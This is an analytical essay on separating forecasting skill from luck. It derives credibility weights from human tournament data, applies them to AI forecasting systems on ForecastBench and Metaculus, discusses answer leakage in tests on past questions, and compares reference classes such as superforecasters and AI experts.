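Himmelstein and colleagues compared forecasters' past results with other information about them, using data from a later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Its 2018 season included 326 volunteers who made at least five forecasts each, choosing from 188 geopolitical questions. Before starting, they took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge.

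The study measured skill in three ways:

- The simple method averaged a person's accuracy after adjusting for the difficulty of each question.
- The hierarchical method also adjusted for how close each question was to its deadline.
- The third method, item response theory, adapted the model of Merkle and colleagues, in which skill matters more on some questions than on others.

Himmelstein and colleagues sorted the questions by resolution date. After every tenth question up to the 80th, they used everything known so far to predict how accurate 216 of the forecasters would be on the last 108 questions. Once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than personal traits did.

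"Past performance" in that result included how active people had been as well as how accurate. The number of forecasts a person had made was a better predictor than accuracy until about 40 questions had resolved. In the 2019 season, which used 547 paid participants with more similar levels of activity, accuracy was the best performance measure from the start. So the 2018 figure of 20 questions reflects the value of effort more than how soon accuracy reveals skill.

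After 80 questions, the simple method explained 34% of the lasting differences between forecasters, the hierarchical method 41%, and item response theory 57%. These figures include the contribution of traits, which explained 14% in a separate analysis of the full group. In 2019, item response theory explained only 35% after 80 questions, probably because each person had made fewer forecasts on each question by then. It reached 53% after 200.

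The study also used a measure of fit that penalises a model for each variable it adds. In 2018, adding performance data made this measure worse at first, with no clear gain until about 60 questions had resolved. This is not a reason to ignore shorter records, because the penalty tests whether several extra variables are worth including in a model, and the credibility formula has no minimum number of questions.

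Measuring skill better did little to improve group forecasts. In 2018, giving more weight to people with good past accuracy reduced the group's Brier score by 7% to 12%, depending on the method. Weighting people by their traits alone reduced it by 12%. In 2019, the reductions were under 5% for past accuracy and 2% for traits. Someone who averages predictions from several AI forecasters probably doesn't need to put much effort into finding exact weights.

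### From a correlation to *k*

Suppose each forecaster answers two sets of *n* questions, with the same skill in both and independent luck. Each average has variance *τ*² + *σ*²/*n*, but the two averages share only the skill, so their covariance is *τ*². Their correlation is therefore

*r* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*) = *n*/(*n* + *k*).

This is the credibility factor for a record of *n* results. Rearranging gives

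*k* = *n*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues randomly split the questions that each of 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters had answered over four years, and found a correlation of 0.75 between the halves. Forecasters had answered 113 questions on average, or 56.5 in each half, which gives an estimate of *k* of 56.5 × 0.25/0.75, or about 19.

| Data | Questions answered in each set | Correlation | *k* |
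|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, four years, random halves | 56.5 | 0.75 | 19 |
| Good Judgment Project, first two years, Cronbach's alpha | 121 | 0.88 | 16.5 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition 2018, earlier and later halves | about 7 | 0.36 to 0.40 | 11 to 13 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition 2019, earlier and later halves | about 27 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 14 to 23 |

All four estimates fall between about 10 and 25, even though the tournaments used different people and questions. Each estimate is calculated as if everyone had answered the average number of questions. That is a poor approximation for 2018, when a few people answered many questions and most answered few.

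The question count in the formula should be the number people answered, not the number the organisers asked. In 2018, each half contained 94 questions, and using 94 with a correlation of 0.36 would give a *k* of 167, more than ten times too high. Counting too few questions makes *k* too low. Atanasov and Himmelstein put the Good Judgment Project figure at 21.5 questions per half, which would make *k* about 7. But 21.5 is half of 43, the average number of questions on which people updated their forecasts, and Atanasov and colleagues scored all the questions people answered.

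The results of the 100 best and 100 worst of the 743 forecasters provide a check on the *k* of 16.5. Standardised scores have a variance of 1, so this *k* implies that skill has a standard deviation of 0.24 and that averages over 15 questions have a standard deviation of 0.35. The average scores of the top and bottom 100 should then differ by about 3.2 standard deviations, or 1.1. The formula gives 15 results a weight of 48%, so the later gap between the same two groups should be about 0.53. The actual gap was 0.54.

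The year-to-year rankings suggest a higher *k*. If forecasters answered 50 questions a year, a correlation of 0.4 would make *k* 75. This is partly because the rankings use the group's typical score for skipped questions, which hides some differences in skill. People may also have changed their methods or effort between years. Comparing random halves wouldn't show that, because each half contains questions from every year. The lasting gap between the best and worst groups suggests that skill did not change much.

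These values apply to scores relative to peers. They also treat each question as one result, although people could update their forecasts before the deadline. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation between halves of 0.83 for people's last forecast on each question but only 0.68 for their first, which correspond to *k* values of 12 and 27. AI forecasters often publish one prediction and don't update it, so 27 is the better starting point for them. A record of five results then gets a weight of 16%, compared with 21% when *k* is 19.

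### What can stand in for a record

When almost nothing has resolved, an observer can look for other signs of skill. The value of a sign can be expressed as a number of resolved questions. If a sign has correlation *c* with true skill, it explains a share *c*² of the differences in skill, and a record of *n* results explains *n*/(*n* + *k*). The two are equally informative when

*n* = *kc*²/(1 − *c*²).

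The table applies this to correlations from Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis of Good Judgment Project data, with *k* = 19. Luck in measured accuracy weakens the published correlations. Dividing them by 0.86, the square root of the 0.74 correlation between halves in their analysis, corrects for this.

| Sign of skill | Correlation with accuracy on other questions | Worth in resolved questions |
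|---|---|---|
| Agreement with peers, all forecasts | 0.60 | 18 |
| Agreement with peers, first forecasts only | 0.52 | 11 |
| Small updates | 0.45 | 7 |
| Frequent updates | 0.32 | 3 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.28 | 2 |
| Political knowledge test | 0.10 | less than 1 |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 | 0 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 0 |

The values for agreement and updating come from people's behaviour on dozens of questions, so they would be lower for someone with only five forecasts. The signs also overlap, so an observer can't simply add them up.

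Agreement with peers is measured as the squared distance between a person's forecast and the group's consensus. It works because the consensus is usually more accurate than most individuals. It can be calculated before any question resolves, but it penalises anyone who is right when the group is wrong. In the Olympiad example, the three forecasts were 8%, 16% and 30%, with an average of 18%. Agreement would have ranked the commenter who said 30% last, although that was the most accurate forecast. Atanasov and Himmelstein also cite a study in which such scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than strong ones. An AI forecaster's distance from the consensus of skilled peers is therefore a reason to examine why it disagrees, but not to dismiss it automatically.

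The size and frequency of a forecaster's updates are separate signs of skill. Atanasov and colleagues found that people who made small updates had more accurate first forecasts, which probably left them less to correct. People who updated often started out no better than others but ended up more accurate. Those whose updates were both small and frequent scored about half a standard deviation better than average.

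Small updates are a sign of skill but don't cause it. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated people's final forecasts as if each update had been 20% to 30% larger, average accuracy improved by 0.3%. An AI forecaster that responds to major news with tiny changes should get no credit for caution. Frequent updating is easier to judge from outside, because an observer can check whether a forecaster revises published dates and probabilities as evidence arrives.

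Written reasoning can also help distinguish skill from luck. In studies that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, forecasters who mentioned comparable past cases tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.32, while those who wrote more about the future tended to be less accurate. In Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, those more in demand with the media and policymakers tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33.

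*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour test that may be much stronger, explaining 75% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy. At face value, that is worth about 57 resolved questions when *k* is 19. The test combines reasoning tasks, such as using base rates (how often similar events have happened), with real forecasting questions. People who scored in the top 20% forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, though a third of existing superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile. According to a commentary of the same name on the blog Telling the Future, the test is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best. Someone who wants others to rely on their AI forecasts can easily spend an hour on the test, but an observer can't make anyone take it.

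### Carrying the results over to AI

Forecasting skill is general in some respects. Mellers and colleagues found that people who did well on one type of question, region or length of forecast tended to do well on others. But their questions all concerned world politics and economics, and stayed open for an average of 109 days. Himmelstein and colleagues caution that their own results may not apply to other subjects. They hypothesize that past performance could be even more informative where forecasters know the subject well.

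Tetlock's study, which covered forecasts up to five years ahead, allows a rough estimate of how much skill carries over between types of forecast. Experts' calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with their calibration on long-term ones, and their calibration inside their specialty correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it. If skill in two areas has correlation *c* and varies equally in both, a record from one area gets *c* times the usual credibility factor when used to judge forecasts in the other. With *k* = 27, five resolved short-term predictions get a weight of 16% in judging the next short-term prediction and, with a *c* of about 0.5, 8% in judging a long-term one. The 8% is probably a little low, because luck in both sets of results weakens the correlations Tetlock found.

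AI forecasters may also differ less in skill than tournament participants, who ranged from keen volunteers to people recruited on a website for paid online tasks. If the standard deviation of skill among AI forecasters is half as large, *τ*² is a quarter as large and *k* rises from 27 to 108. Five results would then have a weight of 4%. AI forecasters may instead differ more, because some rely on detailed models and others on quick impressions.

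Tournament organisers also write their questions so that anyone can judge them. One question in the Good Judgment Project defined a "significant outbreak" of bird flu as at least 20 infections and five casualties. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1964 prediction of a data store with "wide access", a phrase that doesn't specify how many users. When the verdict on an AI forecast depends on how someone interprets a vague term, the interpretation adds luck to the result, so *k* should be higher.

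The tournaments' questions also covered many countries and subjects, so shared surprises probably mattered less than they do for AI forecasts. A *k* of 27 is therefore reasonable for a single clear, short-term AI prediction, but related misses still need the correction for correlation.

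## How much AI forecasting systems differ in skill

Estimates of *k* for people from tournament data range from about 10 to 27. Researchers can estimate *k* for forecasting systems more directly because every system can answer the same questions.

In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) tested seven language models, four from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, on 40 yes-or-no questions from each of three pools. The main pool came from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The second came from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting systems, and the third asked about event counts in ACLED, a database of political violence. The models forecast each question at four stages, from no evidence to a full briefing. Jenkins and Cardei then split the variance of the final Brier scores into parts due to the question, the model, and a remainder.

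In the main test, the question accounted for 85.2% of the variance and the model for 0.5%. The remaining 14.3% combines luck with particular models' tendency to do well or badly on particular questions. An observer who can remove question difficulty, for instance by subtracting peers' scores, gets a *k* of 14.3/0.5, or about 29. An observer with only raw scores must treat the question's share as luck too, which gives 99.5/0.5, or 199.

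The table also lists 1/(1 + *k*), the fraction of the way the current estimate should move toward a new system's first result.

| Question pool | Question share | Model share | *k*, difficulty removed | *k*, raw scores | Gap closed, difficulty removed | Gap closed, raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, briefing writer not told the outcome | 85.2% | 0.5% | 29 | 199 | 3% | 0.5% |
| Manifold, briefing writer told the outcome | 87% | 0.8% | 15 | 124 | 6% | 0.8% |
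| ForecastBench, writer told | 77% | 3.2% | 6 | 30 | 14% | 3% |
| ACLED, writer told | 61% | 7.5% | 4 | 12 | 19% | 8% |

Suppose the estimate of a new system's skill starts at its peers' average, and its first forecast is a miss that scores 0.11 worse than theirs. The estimate should then be 0.004 worse than average with the *k* from the first row, or 0.021 worse with the *k* from the last. Someone who doesn't know how the peers scored should react very little to a first miss, because the score probably depends mostly on the question.

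### How firm the figures are

Seven models are too few to measure a spread in skill precisely. If skill follows a bell curve, a 90% interval around the *k* of 29 runs from about 5 to 280. The interval for ForecastBench runs from 1.5 to 16 and the one for ACLED from 1 to 10, so the three pools may not really differ. Jenkins and Cardei warn that their data can barely estimate the model share. The two Manifold rows use the same models and questions, but *k* halves when the AI that writes the briefings knows how each question turned out.

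The models also came from only two developers and read the same briefings, whereas complete forecasting systems do their own research. Complete systems therefore have more ways to differ in skill, so *k* is probably too high for them.

Jenkins and Cardei compare their result with Kevin Murphy's analysis of ForecastBench scores, which they describe as a hierarchical model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports a simpler analysis of variance with a similar result. It covers 12 set-ups from Murphy's own experiments, each run five times on 400 questions. Differences between questions explained 62.2% of the variance, differences between set-ups explained 2.7%, and everything else explained 35.1%. That gives a *k* of 13 with question difficulty removed and 36 with it included.

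With 12 set-ups and ten times as many questions, the 90% interval around the 13 is narrower, from about 5 to 24. The two analyses are not quite comparable. Murphy scored single runs, while Jenkins and Cardei averaged three forecasts at each stage, which removes some luck. Murphy also used the Brier Index, which penalises confident misses less steeply than the Brier score does, because for a single forecast it is 100 minus the gap in percentage points between the forecast and the outcome.

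A *k* of 13 is a reasonable middle value for a new system whose peers answered the same questions. At that value, a first miss should close about 7% of the gap, with a range of 4% to 17% across the interval. The tournament estimates for people imply 4% to 9%, so there is no good reason to react much more strongly to a machine's first miss than to a person's.

The right *k* also depends on which group of systems the forecaster belongs to. In Metaculus's January to April 2026 tournament, the ten highest-ranked of 173 bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question better than the field. Those ten averages have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, but luck alone gives each one a standard error of about 2.3, even after more than 220 questions, so the data can't show that the leaders differ in skill. Choosing the ten by score narrows their spread, and the full field varies much more. *FutureEval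 Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots nearly matched Metaculus's professional forecasters that season, but a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points per question worse. An observer should therefore use a high *k* for a system known to be among the leaders and a lower one for an unknown bot.

### Why leading systems resemble one another

When question identity explains 85% of the variance, two models' scores on the same questions have a correlation of about 0.86. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising outcome worsens every model's score. Some of it comes from shared information. ForecastBench gives systems the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

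In Murphy's comparison, a formula that used only market prices and base rates, with no language model, scored 69.9 on the Brier Index, where higher is better and always saying 50% scores 50. A leading system from the company Cassi AI scored 70.8, and Murphy's own system scored 73.3. Of the systems tested, only Murphy's was significantly better than the formula overall.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked ForecastBench's market questions on 11 August 2026, when the site had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been given, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons. If several systems follow the same price and the price is wrong, their misses amount to little more than one independent miss, so they are no reason to switch from one of these systems to another.

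### Live comparisons with skilled people

In both major live comparisons in 2026, the best systems performed close to the best human forecasters. On ForecastBench, superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that systems would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

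The best AI forecasting systems have probably already matched superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, found that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often concern one-off events. On questions generated from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

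The superforecasters' answers still date from 2024, though the institute planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Metaculus avoids this problem by giving its professionals and the bots the same questions in the same season and hiding the professionals' answers from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

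| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means 0.3% less. Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer season, which implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so either side could have a modest lead. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot that summer.

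The spring season also shows why counting wins can mislead. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly equal.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, in late August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, one of the companies competing. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that the best systems now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, and asks how far this carries over to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts of how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. An observer can initially assume that a leading system is about as accurate as a skilled human on ordinary short-term questions, but this assumption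 is less secure for unusual ones.

### Long records and repeated runs

An AI forecasting system can build up a long record within days. ForecastBench adds an entry to its preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 data-series questions have resolved, usually about ten days after submission. With a *k* of 13, 225 independent results would give the system's own record a weight of 95%, and one more miss would move the estimate of its skill only 0.4% of the way toward the score on that miss.

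Such results are rarely independent, because many of these questions depend on the same markets and economic conditions over the same few weeks. If the system's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the 225 results provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and the weight on the record falls to 42%.

When questions are correlated, a forecaster can also score well by gambling. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that forecasts American politics in 2025 from the vantage point of 2023, when the 2024 presidential election looks even. The system could assume that one candidate will win and base every other forecast on that. Half the time it would do extremely well and might top the ranking, ahead of a calibrated system, and the other half it would get many questions wrong. Either way, its score would mostly reflect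 whether that one guess was right.

Running an AI forecaster repeatedly on the same question shows how much its forecasts vary, which a person's record can't show. Murphy's agent forecast five times whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It found different evidence across the runs, and its forecasts had a mean of 57% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The site did not display the name in time, so the mean forecast was a miss. But in one run, the agent worked out that the site used static maps that are slow to change, and its final forecast was 28%.

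Someone who saw only that run would have recorded a success. The average Brier score of single runs equals the score of their mean forecast plus the variance between runs. Here the mean forecast scores 0.32 and the variance adds about 0.04. Rerunning the system after a miss therefore shows how much of the bad score came from an unlucky search, but not whether the outcome itself was bad luck, because the event can't be repeated. The rerun must use only information available at the time of the original forecast.

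Averaging several runs before publishing reduces this kind of luck. A change to Murphy's agent that made it keep a structured summary of its evidence also reduced it. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model, the typical spread between runs on market questions fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0.

### When a new version replaces the old one

Long records can become outdated quickly. Developers replace models every few months, and Metaculus let outside competitors change their bots during the season, so one name on a leaderboard may cover several systems. Treating all the results as one record assumes that skill stayed constant, but starting again from the group average after every change discards evidence about the developer.

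Earlier versions of an AI forecaster give a good but imperfect starting estimate of its skill. Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with the same prompt and different models, and left them unchanged all season. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points and its successor, GPT-5.2, averaged 8.6. At the standard setting, GPT-5.1 averaged 4.6 and GPT-5.2 averaged 6.5. The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so neither shows which version was better. Reasoning effort had a more consistent effect. The higher setting scored better in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested, so a change of settings can matter as much as a new version.

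The scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions, also matters. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied how well rankings of AI agents would hold up in tests on tasks such as programming and web browsing. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had reliability scores between 0.935 and 0.994, where 1 is perfect. Rankings of the underlying models, meant to hold across scaffolds, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. These were not forecasting tests, but the results are a reason to be careful about judging one forecasting product by the record of another that uses the same model.

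The credibility formula can include an earlier version's record. Suppose the skills of successive versions have a correlation *c* and the old version has a long record. The new version's starting estimate is then *c* times the old version's distance from the group average. Knowing the old version leaves only a share 1 − *c*² of the variance in skill unexplained, so

*k* for the new version = *k*/(1 − *c*²).

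With a *k* of 13 and an assumed *c* of 0.8, the new *k* is 36. If the old version was 0.010 better than its peers, the estimate for the new version starts at 0.008 better. A first miss that scores 0.11 worse than peers lowers that estimate to 0.005 better. The estimate for a system from an unknown developer would start at zero, and the same miss would lower it to 0.008 worse than average. If the new version also has a new scaffold, *c* should be lower, which moves the starting estimate towards the group average and makes the first miss count for more.

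The comparison also has to allow for general progress. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best Brier score for a model improved from 0.117 in October 2024 to 0.102 a year later. If a system stays the same while its peers improve at that rate, it falls 0.015 behind them in a year, which is more than the whole advantage in the example. Its new misses relative to peers may therefore reflect their progress rather than its own decline.

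### Tests on past questions

Developers often can't wait for questions to resolve, so they test a new version on past events and try to hide any information from after the forecast date. These tests produce long track records quickly, but the answers can leak to the system in several ways.

The choice of questions can reveal the outcome. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A system that knows it is being tested in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a yes could not yet be confirmed. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial to forecast for the same reason.

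Search engines also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues searched for the name of the group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, limiting results to pages from before the announcement. One result, supposedly from January 2024, mentioned the prize, which was announced that October. A model may also know about events after its official training cutoff, because developers publish that date as a guide for users, not a guarantee.

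Jenkins and Cardei's study shows how much leakage through briefings could improve forecasts. With no evidence, the models gave the actual outcome an average probability of 52%. Full briefings raised this to 57% if the AI that wrote them did not know the outcome and to 69% if it did, even though it was told not to state the answer. A check for explicit giveaways had found them in only 1.67% of cases. Jenkins and Cardei note that the uninformed writer may have found weaker evidence, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

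That result also makes low leakage rates elsewhere less reassuring. Murphy filtered search results by date, used a second model to remove leaks, and found later information in only 1.5% of the remaining results. Those precautions are better than most, but a count of obvious leaks doesn't measure how much subtle ones helped the forecaster.

Leakage makes the starting estimate of a system's skill too favourable, which distorts how a later miss is judged. If a system seems excellent on past questions and then does worse on live ones, an observer may think it has deteriorated, when it was never that good. The safest record uses only forecasts that a fixed version of the system made before the outcomes were known. For tests on past events, Paleka and colleagues recommend using the model's release date as a stricter limit than its stated training cutoff, since a model whose weights stay fixed can't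 have learned from anything later. Even then, search results can reveal the answer.

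## Which group an AI forecaster should be compared with

An obvious comparison group for a forecasting system is other systems that answer the same questions. People who forecast AI belong to several groups, so an observer has to choose which one to use. The choice matters because, with a *k* of 27, the group average still has 84% of the weight in the estimate after five resolved predictions.

Statisticians call the group that supplies the starting estimate the reference class. The same person might do AI research, help run an AI company, qualify as a superforecaster and have short timelines (expect AGI soon). Each description puts the person in a class with a different forecasting record.

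### The reference class problem

In his nineteenth-century book *The Logic of Chance*, John Venn imagines that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, but they support opposite advice for an English person with tuberculosis. Figures for English people with tuberculosis would be better, but there may be few such cases, and the patient's age and job define even narrower groups.

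Philosophers usually treated the reference class problem as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects the other main accounts of probability, including those based on degrees of belief, whenever they are informative enough to guide action. Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears if we treat every probability as dependent on a description. A forecast can have one chance of being right given that a superforecaster made it and another given that an AI researcher made it, and both can be correct. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which probability to act on.

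The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That rules out some bad choices, but it doesn't settle which class to use when two equally narrow ones give different estimates. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can limit the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for a single case. With hundreds of forecasters, a researcher can test which groupings correlate with accuracy. An observer judging one AI forecaster has to rely on such studies.

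### A survey of people who follow AI closely

The largest group record for 2025 comes from the website AI Digest, which asked 421 people to forecast AI progress to the end of that year. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The participants were therefore typical of people who worry about AI safety, not of AI researchers as a whole.

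| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
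| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median was close on two of the five tests, somewhat high on SWE-bench and too low on the other two. The big error was on revenue, and part of it came from an out-of-date starting figure, since the three companies' actual total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But revenue also grew almost fivefold, while many participants expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the right starting point.

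Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained it, so these participants were close to calibrated as a group. On revenue, 42% of the ranges missed the outcome, compared with 13% on SWE-bench. Because so many participants missed on revenue, a miss there is weaker evidence of personal overconfidence than a miss on SWE-bench would be.

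Participants' timelines made almost no difference to their scores. On the five tests, where higher scores are better, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those with later dates averaged +0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Epoch AI reports a *p*-value of 0.39, which implies that the true gap is probably between 0.09 in favour of the short-timeline group and 0.24 in favour of the other. These results give no reason to raise or lower the starting estimate for a forecaster based only on their having short timelines.

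The date of each person's answer mattered more. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the outcome, and the median made afterward was about 10% above it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, came 41st of 413 (top 10%) in the ranking that AI Futures Project reports, but 8th of the 138 who answered before the announcement (top 6%). The second ranking is fairer because the later participants had seen a result that the earlier ones had to guess.

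### Superforecasters and AI experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paid for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on those questions. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, puts the most and least accurate groups 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

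On AI the two groups did differ. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
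| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. All four outcomes happened because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected in 2022, so they were not independent. Multiplying their ratios gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, which overstates the evidence. Counting them as a single result of average strength gives 2.8 to 1. An observer who began with equal trust in the two groups on AI questions should then put about 74% of that trust in the experts.

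The climate questions are a reason for caution about the experts' advantage on AI, some of which may come from a general optimism about their own subject that happened to suit the period. Experts in both fields expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did, but the faster progress came only in AI. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than superforecasters did.

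The tournament also offers a comparison that doesn't require choosing a class. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute notes that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules. Still, for most AI predictions, an observer can work out what the trend implied at the time and check whether the forecaster did better.

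### Todd's ranking

The writer Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, later checked how well various groups had predicted AI progress over 18 months. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

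Todd's own forecasts for two benchmarks were too low as well. In August 2025, as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI, Todd forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Three of Todd's other panel forecasts were inside their stated ranges or on course to be.

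Todd gives two main reasons for the low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also failed to appreciate that progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 10% to 20% is the same size as one from 2% to 4%. Either habit would lower several forecasts at once, so the two misses are weaker evidence than two independent misses would be. Todd reports having corrected both habits by the end of 2025, so the misses are a poorer guide to Todd's later forecasts.

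The ranking of groups has a similar weakness. Nearly every surprise in those 18 months was in the same direction, so ranking groups by accuracy is almost the same as ranking them by how much progress they expected. A year of slow progress could reverse the ranking. The company leaders also answered different questions from the panel.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous site that grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, gives a less flattering record of prominent forecasts. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked four as misses, three of them by the company leaders Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. This record is compatible with Todd's verdict. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18, so they can be roughly right about where AI is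 going and still miss nearly every deadline. A reader can therefore trust company leaders as a group fairly well on AI's direction, but can't plan around their dates.

### One miss under two classes

The same miss can raise or lower the estimate of a forecaster's skill, depending on the comparison group. Suppose someone who is both an AI researcher and a superforecaster gave a 5% chance in 2022 to AI winning Olympiad gold by July 2025. Their Brier score for that miss is 0.90. If the tournament's group figures are used as the peers' forecasts, superforecasters scored 0.95 and experts 0.84, so the person did 0.05 better than the superforecasters and 0.07 worse than the experts. If this is the person's first resolved prediction and *k* is 27, the estimate of their skill relative to peers moves by 1/28 of the difference. It rises by 0.002 when they are compared with superforecasters and falls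 by 0.002 when they are compared with experts.

The starting points matter much more. On the four AI questions, the superforecasters' group forecasts in the table average a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' average 0.58, a gap of 0.24. The four results share a cause, so suppose an observer treats only a sixth of that gap, 0.04, as a lasting difference on AI questions.

| Class chosen | Estimate before the miss | Estimate after the miss |
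|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.000 | 0.002 better |
| AI experts | 0.040 better | 0.038 better |
| Halfway between the two | 0.020 better | 0.020 better |

All the estimates are relative to the superforecasters' average. Moving the person from one class to the other changes the estimate more than ten times as much as the miss does. Without data on people who belong to both classes, halfway between the two is a sensible starting point. Relative to that starting point, the 5% forecast was about as bad as expected.

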